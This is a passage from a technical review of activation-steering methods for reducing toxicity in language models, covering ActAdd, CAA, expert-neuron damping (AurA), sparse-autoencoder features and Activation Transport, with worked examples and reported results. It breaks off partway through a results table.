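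### Early results on toxicity

Turner and colleagues tested ActAdd on random sets of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. They report the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the later Apple experiments report toxicity rates. The average score fell by 16% for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, from 0.134 to 0.112, and by 5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 0.114 to 0.108. The perplexity of the text rose from 8.9 to 13.8 for OPT and from 6.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3.

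An October 2024 version of the paper claimed the best result so far on this task, but the comparison was unfair. It took the competing methods' scores from earlier papers, which sampled from all possible tokens. ActAdd sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 30%, and its settings also discouraged repetition. Either setting could change toxicity and perplexity without any steering. A later revision withdrew the claim. In its more uniform tests, ActAdd lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by 20%, while the best competing method lowered it by 29%.

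The mean-centring experiment is smaller still. Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of toxic comments from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled online comments. They computed one vector from non-toxic comments and another from "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5. The centred "loving" vector reduced toxicity the most, ahead of both ActAdd and the same vector without centring. The non-toxic vector also reduced toxicity without making the text much more cheerful, which is closer to what a moderator would want. The results are averages of a classifier's log-probabilities, so we can't compare them with toxicity rates. GPT-2 Small was already a very weak model in 2023.

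These early experiments show that a fixed vector can reduce toxicity, but they give little evidence of how well it would work on a current model. Later papers compare ActAdd and ITI with newer methods under the same conditions.

### Why strength has no natural limit

In the two-unit example, take a toxic activation of $(4, 1)$ and add the mean difference $(-2, 1)$ at different strengths.

| Strength | New activation | Distance from the non-toxic mean |
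|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(4, 1)$ | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | $(3, 1.5)$ | 2.1 |
| 1 | $(2, 2)$ | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | $(1.2, 2.4)$ | 0.4 |
| 3 | $(-2, 4)$ | 3.6 |

At a strength of 3, the activation is further from the non-toxic mean than it was at the start, and it is 5.8 from the toxic mean. The later layers then receive an input unlike the activations that either kind of text produces. The activation can move past the target because $\lambda v$ grows with $\lambda$ without limit.

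With a mean difference, $\lambda = 1$ moves the average toxic activation to the non-toxic mean, but other activations need different strengths. The activation $(4, 1)$ would need 1.4 to get as close as possible to the non-toxic mean. A harmless activation already at that mean, $(1, 2)$, would need 0, and a strength of 1 moves it away to $(-1, 3)$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same criticism of CAA, which does not account for how much of the behaviour the input already shows.

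The right strength also depends on how long $v$ is compared with the activations. Panickssery and colleagues note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially from layer to layer, so the same vector is a large change in an early layer and a small one in a late layer. The scale of activations also differs between models. Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 60 to change the genre of stories by GPT-2 Small, but 3 was enough for their example with Llama 2 7B. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of controlling verb tense, searched strengths from 5 to 40 for Llama-3-8B on one task and from 200 to 800 for Qwen-2-7B. Even for Llama alone, the best setting was a strength of 5 at layer 13 on one task and 15 at layer 11 on another.

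Steering too strongly can ruin the generated text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares several small models at strengths of 0.005 and 0.05. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.8 to 52.1, so its text got worse but stayed readable. At 0.05, Llama-3.2's perplexity reached 1,870, and Qwen2.5's exceeded 2,400 as it began to produce Chinese tokens. Gemma-3's perplexity stayed low only because it kept repeating words such as "contentment".

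The damage a vector does depends on its direction as well as how far it moves the activations. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress a model's tendency to make things up by adding vectors at layers 19 to 32. The researchers compared vectors taken from activations at the last token of the prompt with vectors taken from activations in the response. At a strength of −1.5, perplexity on ordinary text was 13.85 with the prompt vectors and 276 with the response vectors, while random vectors hardly changed perplexity. The response vectors also steered the model less effectively.

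In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) present what they call the first theory of how strength affects the output. The theory predicts that some effects can reverse as strength increases, and they tested its predictions on eleven models. Li and colleagues had already seen such a reversal in practice, when their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose with strength and then fell. Stopping at the first improvement may therefore miss the best strength, and assuming that more is better may overshoot it.

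### Fourteen choices behind one vector

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, list 14 settings to choose before adding a vector, covering how to build the pairs of examples, compute the vector and apply it. With just two options each, there would be $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations.

They steered models towards toxic, sycophantic or untrue text, rather than away from it, to train classifiers to detect it. Even with most settings fixed, they generated 320 sets of text, covering four concepts, four ways of computing the vector, two models and ten strengths. Higher strengths produced more of the concept but made the text less coherent and less varied. Only 41 of the 136 configurations they tested in full produced better training data than prompting did.

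Some researchers, including Deshpande and colleagues in their main experiments, steer every layer at once to avoid searching for the best one. This makes the choice of steering strength more critical, as the collapse of DeepSeek-7B under CAA at every layer suggests.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average may still fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred the intended answer,

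$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a straight line and called its slope the *steerability*. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the preference by 2. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

All 40 sets contained questions with negative slopes, and in several sets these made up almost half of the questions. If a vector like this raises the average slightly, it changes nearly as many answers in the wrong direction as in the right one.

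Part of the variation came from the answer format, not the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training pairs. In some datasets the answer format explained much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

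They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the vectors worked less well on average. They tended to transfer worse when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot, although this relationship was weak. That is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

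These results all concern a single answer token in a multiple-choice test, so the "almost half" figure may not apply to toxicity in free text. The early toxicity experiments don't show whether it does, because an average score can fall even if steering makes some continuations more toxic. Comparing each prompt's score with and without steering, over several samples, would show whether that happens.

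In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) later applied CAA to 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and looked for signs that predict failure. Steering is less reliable when the differences from individual training pairs point in many directions, because their average then represents few of them well. It is also less reliable when positive and negative examples overlap along the steering vector. Researchers can check for both problems before generating any text. Braun concludes that many behaviours have no single direction that a fixed vector could represent.

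*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. CAA was not among the methods, so this is only indirect evidence about it, but the original papers on those methods had also tested only a few models. Deshpande and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 consistently better than the 32-billion-parameter version.

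### Whether better tuning would help

Poor data, the wrong layer or badly scaled vectors may explain some of these failures. Tan and colleagues themselves suggest that some of their datasets may have been too small or of low quality. The experiments on mean-centring and deception show that changing how the vector is computed can make a large difference.

The evidence on whether better data improves steering is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen. But each dataset tests a different behaviour, so this could mean that some behaviours are hard to steer with any examples. Braun kept the behaviours fixed and compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the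 same behaviours. More examples may not help much either, since Li and colleagues found that truthfulness levelled off early as the training set grew. Completely new examples could still help, but these results make poor data a less convincing explanation for steering failures.

A poor choice of layer explains the negative slopes even less well. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate validation questions and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. The best layer was similar for many behaviours, and the negative slopes appeared at these chosen layers. Steering might still work better at another layer for a few behaviours.

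Normalisation means rescaling the vectors, for example to length one, so that a given strength is comparable across behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues do this, and it makes searching easier. But doubling the length of $v$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so if an input has a negative slope, normalisation only changes how far it is pushed in the wrong direction. Correcting such an input requires a different direction or no intervention, which is impossible when the same vector is added to every input.

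## Damping single neurons and learned features

A steering vector changes activations by the same amount for every input, whereas the effect of a multiplier depends on the activation. Multiplying by 0.4 lowers an activation of 10 by 6 but leaves an activation of 0 unchanged. So if some units respond mainly to toxic text, turning them down should reduce insults and leave most other text alone. Success depends on whether such units exist and how many there are.

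### How to recognise an expert neuron

Researchers often call a unit a *neuron*. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found that a single neuron in an older type of language model tracked the sentiment of a text. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) looked for similar neurons in transformers, and Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, turned the idea into a steering method. An *expert neuron* is one whose activation detects a concept, although nobody trained it to do so.

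To score a neuron, they run sentences with and without the concept through the model and record the neuron's highest activation in each sentence. They then ask how well this one number separates the two groups. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff measured the separation with average precision, a score that depends on the share of sentences containing the concept. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, changed to the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), because a useless detector always gets 0.5 on it. For toxicity, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-toxic one:

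$$\text{AUROC} = P(z_{\text{toxic}} > z_{\text{non-toxic}}).$$

Suppose two toxic sentences give a neuron activations of 6 and 3, and five non-toxic ones give 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The 6 is higher than all five non-toxic values, and the 3 is higher than three of them. The toxic sentence therefore has the higher activation in 8 of the 10 pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic sentence, so the AUROC is 0.8.

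### Setting experts to a fixed value

To make a model write about a concept, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff set the activations of the $k$ best expert neurons to fixed values, whatever the input. Each neuron's value is its highest activation in a sentence, averaged over sentences that contain the concept, so it is above the neuron's usual level for most tokens. The later layers then receive roughly the signals they would get from a text about the concept.

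Steering takes very few neurons. The researchers looked at 414,720 neurons in GPT-2 Large and steered the model towards birds, starting from "Once upon a time". With 40 experts fixed, the printed example contains no birds. With 60 it mentions house sparrows, and with 200 (0.048% of the neurons) it ends by repeating the word "bird". In another experiment, they fixed experts for "woman" in GPT-2 Medium until the model was equally likely to continue a sentence about someone's occupation with "she" or "he". This took a median of 15 experts.

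They also checked the ranking. For the prompts they tested, fixing the 30 top-ranked experts changed the output more than fixing lower-ranked groups of 30 or random neurons. But the effect did not fall steadily with rank, which suggests that average precision misses some useful neurons.

The same paper briefly reports, without figures, that setting experts to zero did not work for removing a concept. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues later measured this variant and named it Det<sub>zero</sub>. Written as affine maps, both variants have $\omega = 0$, but $\beta$ is the average activation when adding a concept and 0 when silencing one. In a table of earlier methods, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues list Det<sub>zero</sub> with the average as $\beta$, which would add the concept instead of silencing it.

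### AurA

Silencing a neuron also removes whatever else it contributes. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues therefore proposed AurA (AUROC adaptation), which turns each expert down according to how well it detects toxicity. They rescale the AUROC to a *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one, and subtract it from 1 to get the multiplier:

$$\text{Gini} = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1, \qquad a' = (1 - \text{Gini})\,a.$$

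The neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 has a Gini coefficient of 0.6 and a multiplier of 0.4, so an activation of 5 becomes 2. With an AUROC of 0.55, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the activation would become 4.5. AurA leaves neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or less unchanged. It acts only on the linear layers outside attention. Like other affine maps, it can be merged into their weights, so it need not slow the model down.

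AurA has no strength parameter to tune because the AUROC determines both which neurons to change and by how much. In MPT-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, silencing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity to over 1,000, and so did multiplying them all by the best constant factor. AurA can change the same neurons without such a large increase because it barely dampens the weak detectors, whose AUROC is only slightly above 0.5.

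This convenience means that users can't adjust AurA to accept higher perplexity in return for a larger reduction in toxicity. When the researchers tuned both the constant factor and the number of neurons for MPT-7B, they reduced toxicity 2.3-fold, and perplexity rose by 0.92. AurA reduced toxicity 1.8-fold, and perplexity rose by 0.34.

AurA also cannot add a concept. Its multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they can only move activations towards zero and cannot activate an inactive neuron. For this reason, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues left it out of their tests of adding concepts. When they tried to make models more truthful, AurA changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than 0.2 percentage points, while a version of ITI raised it by 3.5 points on Gemma 2 2B and 4.7 on Llama3-8B. They also tried AurA on image generators and got noisy images.

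### What AurA achieves

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues scored the neurons of seven models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw comments, then tested the models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each toxicity score combines 25 continuations per prompt, so it is much higher than the toxicity rate for a single continuation. The zero-shot column gives average accuracy on five tests of common sense and general knowledge, with no solved examples in the prompt.

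| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, best experts silenced | Toxicity, AurA | Wikipedia perplexity, unsteered → AurA | Zero-shot accuracy, unsteered → AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 → 28.11 | 0.389 → 0.389 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 → 9.52 | 0.504 → 0.480 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 → 7.63 | 0.571 → 0.569 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 → 6.32 | 0.479 → 0.466 |
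| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 → 5.98 | 0.552 → 0.542 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 → 7.96 | 0.531 → 0.529 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 → 6.96 | 0.572 → 0.572 |

AurA lowers toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 in every model tested, and accuracy falls by at most 2.4 percentage points. People who compared the texts also judged AurA's to be about half as toxic on average.

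The headline 2.2-fold reduction in toxicity comes from Mistral-7B, but simply silencing experts in that model reduced toxicity 3.7-fold, with a smaller rise in perplexity (0.54 instead of 0.72) and almost the same accuracy. Silencing also removed more toxicity from Llama 2, but lowered accuracy by four points. In the other five models it reduced toxicity by no more than 13%, which is consistent with the earlier remark, based on experiments with GPT-2, that silencing doesn't work.

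The comparison somewhat favours silencing, because the researchers chose the number of neurons separately for each model and reported the setting with the least toxicity. Even so, the large gap on Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral and Llama 2 both have gated feed-forward layers, which the other five models lack, and the researchers suggest studying whether this matters. Newer Llama and Gemma models also have gated layers, so the two exceptions may be a better guide to current models than the other five.

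Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues later tested AurA, but not silencing, on two of these newer models. AurA lowered the toxicity rate from 4.17% to 2.12% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% in Llama3-8B. Perplexity rose by less than 0.5, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. ITI lowered toxicity further, to 0.74% and 1.60%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy by about half a point.

AurA also worked against most prompts that instructed a model to be toxic. It halved the toxicity of Falcon-7B-instruct on average when such instructions preceded the text. It failed on some instructions to be unethical or foolish, probably because the Jigsaw sentences contain few examples of either.

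AurA makes the model much worse at predicting toxic comments, with a median rise in perplexity of 193. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues count this as a success because it makes toxic text less likely. But the model might also become worse at recognising abuse, which would be a drawback for a company that used it for that purpose. And if annotators had wrongly labelled harmless dialect as toxic, AurA would also turn down neurons that respond to the dialect.

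### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to insults may also respond to something unrelated, such as medical terms, so turning it down affects both. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network meant to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of *features*, most of which are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

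Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder first *encodes* the activations $x$ as features $h$, and then *decodes* the features into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each column $v_f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for feature $f$. For Gemma, the autoencoders turn 2,304 activations into about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

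The obvious way to steer is to encode, set a toxic feature to zero, decode, and give the result to the next layer. But $\hat{x}$ is never exactly equal to $x$, so the model would run on slightly wrong activations even if nobody changed a feature. One can correct for this by adding the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ back after the change. If $h'$ stands for the edited features, the result is

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h' + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}(h' - h).$$

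When the only edit is to set feature $f$ to zero, this becomes $x' = x - h_f v_f$. For example, if $x = (5, 3)$ and a toxic feature has $h_f = 2$ and $v_f = (0.6, 0.8)$, removing the feature gives $(3.8, 1.4)$. The accuracy of the reconstruction doesn't affect this result.

Goyal and colleagues tested two interventions. *Ablation* sets the toxic features to zero. What they call *steering* leaves the original activations in place and subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction,

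$$x' = x - \alpha_f v_f,$$

which avoids the reconstruction error altogether. In its simplest form this is an ordinary steering vector whose direction comes from the autoencoder. The researchers set $\alpha_f$ to between 0.5 and 2.5 times the highest activation of the feature in the autoencoder's training data. At the upper settings, they therefore subtract far more of the feature than any text in those data contained.

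To find toxic features, they ran a string of swear words and slurs through the autoencoder, took the features that activated most strongly or most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand using machine-written descriptions. This left three to eight features per layer for each selection method.

### Detoxification with learned features

Goyal and colleagues used the 1,199 especially challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, an open classifier. Ablation lowered the average score by about 0.14 for GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma.

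Steering reduced toxicity much more. Subtracting a single feature at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small brought toxicity close to zero at the two highest strengths, but a language model judge rated nearly all of GPT-2's texts incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its texts stayed about as fluent as before. For comparison, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured 0.488 for unsteered Gemma 2 2B with the same prompts and classifier.

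Goyal and colleagues don't know why Gemma tolerated the intervention so much better. Gemma is larger and its autoencoder has a different activation function, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

They also tested steering only when a toxic feature exceeded a tenth of its highest known activation, either for the whole text or for the individual token. GPT-2 then stayed more fluent but produced more toxic text than under constant steering. In Gemma, the conditional versions worked nearly as well as constant steering.

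The results on general ability are harder to interpret. Even at the highest strength, accuracy on seven standard language tests stayed about the same, apart from a drop of about 6% for GPT-2 on one of them. Yet at that strength GPT-2 could no longer write a coherent sentence. The researchers conclude that damping leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes it worse at choosing replacement words. However, the tests are mostly multiple choice, so they may not detect this kind of damage. GPT-2 Small's accuracy may also have been too low to begin with to fall much.

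With a dictionary of 65,000 features instead of 16,000, Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average. This is an effect of *feature splitting*, in which a single feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a large one. For example, a feature for words starting with L might split into one for capital letters and one for small letters. Subtracting one of the narrow features leaves the others active. When the researchers subtracted the sum of the toxic directions, the gap between the two dictionaries shrank to 0.01.

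Two choices probably make the results look better than they are. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most. They also used swear words to search for features, and toxicity classifiers rely heavily on particular words. Both the features and the classifier might miss a politely worded threat. The researchers list their narrow definition of toxicity as a limitation.

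Unlike with a fine-tuned model, people can inspect which texts activate a feature before they suppress it. In a small manual check, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions could still explain why slurs are harmful, although steering garbled some of the slurs. But the method needs a sparse autoencoder for the specific model and layer being steered, and training one takes much more work than averaging activations. Goyal and colleagues chose their two models mainly because other researchers had already published autoencoders for them. Sparse autoencoders also exist for image generators.

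More recent work tries to select features better. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) compares 300 highly toxic prompts with 300 mild ones and takes the ten features whose average activations differ most, instead of checking features by hand. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers features in several layers together. Some of its steered texts read more naturally than the originals, but others become flat, less coherent or only loosely related to the original, so steering can also reduce fluency in models other than GPT-2 Small.

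### Few neurons or many

If a handful of neurons caused a model's toxicity, one could dampen them and leave the rest of the model alone. The best-known argument for this view comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the paper found that DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic mainly by dampening a few toxic neurons.

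To define a toxic neuron, these studies look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector. A neuron counts as toxic if $v_i$ points in the direction that a linear classifier associates with toxic text.

Yang and colleagues tested the claim by *activation patching*. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 16.5% in Mistral-7B. The claim holds up worst for the two newest models, Llama-3.1-8B (3.1%) and Gemma 2 2B (2.5%).

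The rest of the effect came from small changes in a very large number of neurons. DPO shifted slightly more than half of all neurons away from the toxic direction and the others towards it, so the reduction in toxicity was the difference between two large totals. Patching all the neurons that shifted away reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Many of these neurons have vectors that point away from toxicity, and DPO raises their activations. AurA has no equivalent because it never amplifies a neuron.

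This shows how DPO works, but it doesn't prove that toxicity itself is spread out. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, which may favour many small changes even where a few large ones would be enough.

*Projecting Out the Malice* provides more direct evidence. Silencing the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the average Detoxify score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Toxicity can remain because the neurons' contributions are combined in a weighted sum. If $v_i$ points away from swear words and $m_i$ is negative, neuron $i$ makes swearing more likely. The remaining neurons can therefore produce the toxic direction together, although none of them looks toxic by itself.

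The same paper argues that all layers share a small set of toxic directions, and proposes removing these from the weights. One of its arguments is that when the researchers multiplied a toxic direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to the activations of other layers, the vocabulary tokens closest to those activations became swear words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with such a large multiplier the added direction would probably dominate the original activations.

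AurA changes every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, which is far more than a handful, so it doesn't show that only a few neurons matter. In MPT-7B, halving the activations of up to about 4,000 expert neurons still gave a good trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. Doing the same to random neurons raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity, so the choice of neurons matters even though toxicity can be spread over thousands of them.

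The location also varies between models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, a small share of neurons in the early feed-forward layers accounted for much of the difference between toxic and neutral prompts. Another measure pointed to early layers in TinyLlama but late ones in Llama-3.2-3B, and to both attention and feed-forward layers in each. Editing the feed-forward layers of these two models lowered the share of unsafe replies by 6.4 and 5.6 percentage points, while editing the attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points.

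Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues look for neurons that respond to toxic text, while Yang and colleagues look for neurons that make the model produce it. A neuron can do one without the other, so a good detector may be a poor place to intervene. *CausalDetox* (2026) shows this for attention heads. Removing heads in order of their estimated causal effect on toxicity lowered toxicity steadily and left perplexity stable. When the heads that best detected toxicity were removed instead, toxicity went up and down, and perplexity had risen dramatically by the time 36 heads were gone. This is a reason to choose units by the effect of changing them, for instance by learning which units to change, as Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues do.

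## Mapping activations from a source to a target distribution

A steering vector adds a number to each activation, and AurA multiplies each activation by a number. Activation Transport (AcT), by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, can do both. It chooses the two numbers for each unit by comparing the distribution of the unit's activations on toxic sentences with their distribution on non-toxic ones.

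Adding a constant moves every activation by the same amount, so it corrects the mean of a distribution but not its spread. The researchers found that the standard deviation of a unit's activations in Gemma 2 2B often differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences. If a unit's activations vary more in toxic text, some will stay outside the non-toxic range even after a shift aligns the means.

### Optimal transport in one dimension

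Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here, moving an activation from $a$ to $b$ adds the squared distance $(a-b)^2$ to that total.

For a single unit, the cheapest solution is to keep the values in order. Take two source values $a_1 < a_2$ and two target values $b_1 < b_2$. Sending $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$ costs more than keeping the order, and the difference is

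$$\left[(a_1-b_2)^2 + (a_2-b_1)^2\right] - \left[(a_1-b_1)^2 + (a_2-b_2)^2\right] = 2(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1) > 0.$$

One should therefore sort both lists and match the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. The same rule for whole distributions is

$$T^*(a) = Q(F(a)),$$

where $F(a)$ is the share of source values up to $a$, and $Q$ gives the target value at the same rank. An activation at the 90th percentile of the toxic distribution moves to the 90th percentile of the non-toxic one.

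The toxic and non-toxic sentences don't have to correspond to each other, because the method pairs their activations by sorting them. This makes the examples much easier to collect than the matched pairs that CAA needs.

### Fitting a straight line

The exact map is a different curve for every unit, and storing all these curves would take too much memory. *Linear-AcT* replaces each curve with a straight line, $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$. If $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values, it chooses the $\omega$ and $\beta$ that minimise

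$$\sum_i \left(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\right)^2.$$

This is an ordinary regression of the sorted target values on the sorted source values. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = m_b - \omega m_a$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two means. Substituting this back leaves only the centred values, $\tilde a_{(i)} = a_{(i)} - m_a$ and $\tilde b_{(i)} = b_{(i)} - m_b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\omega$ to zero then gives

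$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)} \tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}.$$

Suppose the source values are $(0, 2, 4)$ and the target values are $(1, 2, 3)$. Both means are 2, so a steering vector based on the mean difference would change nothing. The centred values are $(-2, 0, 2)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$, which gives $\omega = 4/8 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2 - 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$. The map sends 0 to 1, 2 to 2 and 4 to 3, which are the target values.

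The paper's preprint has a misprint in this formula that puts the squared target values in the denominator. In the example, that would give $\omega = 2$ and $\beta = -2$, and the map would stretch the source values to $(-2, 2, 6)$ instead of narrowing them. The conference version has the correct formula.

For two bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the exact transport map has slope $\sigma_b / \sigma_a$. Linear-AcT's slope is this ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists, so Linear-AcT matches the target's spread if the two distributions have the same shape and falls slightly short otherwise.

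If the spreads are also equal, the slope is 1 and the map becomes $a + m_b - m_a$. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues call this plain mean shift *Mean-AcT* and use it as a baseline.

### Strength, range and order of layers

The strength $\lambda$ again sets how far each activation moves towards its mapped value. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the source values in the example move halfway to the target, to $(0.5, 2, 3.5)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ they reach it. Settings above 1 are possible but make little sense. With $\lambda = 2$ all three values become 2, so the unit no longer distinguishes between inputs, and with $\lambda = 3$ their order reverses.

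The map is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few examples to fit it, so the researchers apply it only within the range of the source values when removing a concept. This restriction matters most if the source distribution is narrower than the target, because the slope is then above 1 and the map pushes unusual activations even further out. When adding a concept, they apply the map everywhere.

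A toxicity test compared ranges of source values, from the middle fifth to no limit. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range reduced toxicity the most among the settings that kept the rise in Wikipedia perplexity below 1. Without a limit, perplexity rose further.

In the example, an activation of 4 becomes 3, but the range check has the odd side effect of leaving an activation of 4.1 unchanged. Activations may fall outside the range fairly often, because the range comes from activations averaged over whole sentences, and the activations of single tokens vary more than those averages.

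Because steering one layer changes the inputs to the next, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues fit the maps in order:

1. Record the activations at the first chosen layer and fit its maps.
2. Run the example sentences again with those maps in place.
3. Record the activations at the next layer, fit its maps, and continue upwards.

This procedure needs about two runs of the examples per layer, but still no backpropagation.

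Fitting the layers in order is only slightly better than fitting them all at once. With Linear-AcT on Gemma's normalisation layers, the toxicity rate was 0.56% when the layers were fitted in order and 0.65% when they were fitted all at once. Fitting in order did better in all six comparisons across two models, but each difference was smaller than the variation between runs. One possible reason for the small benefit is that, in the paper's definition, the non-toxic examples also pass through the earlier maps. A mean shift then moves the toxic and non-toxic examples by about the same amount, so the gap between them at the next layer hardly changes. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues later trained the maps of all layers jointly instead.

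The toxicity experiments use the range check by default, which prevents the maps from being merged into the model's weights. The toxicity results therefore don't come from the merged version, which adds no overhead at run time.

### Earlier methods in the same form

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues present many earlier methods as special cases of a linear map.

| Method | Multiplier $\omega$ | Added number $\beta$ |
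|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| CAA, and ITI with mean differences | 1 | $m_b - m_a$ |
| ITI with a classifier | 1 | Taken from the classifier's normal |
| AurA | 1 − Gini | 0 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | $m_b - m_a$ |
| Linear-AcT | Slope of the sorted regression | $m_b - \omega m_a$ |

The shared form makes the methods easy to compare, but most of them don't solve the transport problem. CAA does so only if the source and target distributions are identical except for their means. AurA moves activations towards zero, regardless of where the non-toxic values are.

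Mean-AcT and CAA have the same formula, and for a mean shift the bounded strength is the usual multiplier with a recommended maximum of 1. However, CAA collects activations from the last token of each example, while AcT averages them over all tokens. In a test of Linear-AcT on Gemma, using the last token gave a toxicity rate of 0.47% and an MMLU score of 48.5%. Averaging gave 0.70% and 51.9%, so it removed slightly less toxicity but preserved more of the model's knowledge.

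### Head-to-head results on toxicity

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues compared the methods in five runs of 1,000 prompts. For each method, the table shows the layers and strength that gave the lowest classifier-measured toxicity rate while keeping Wikipedia perplexity within their limit.

| Model and method | Strength | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
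| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | – | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
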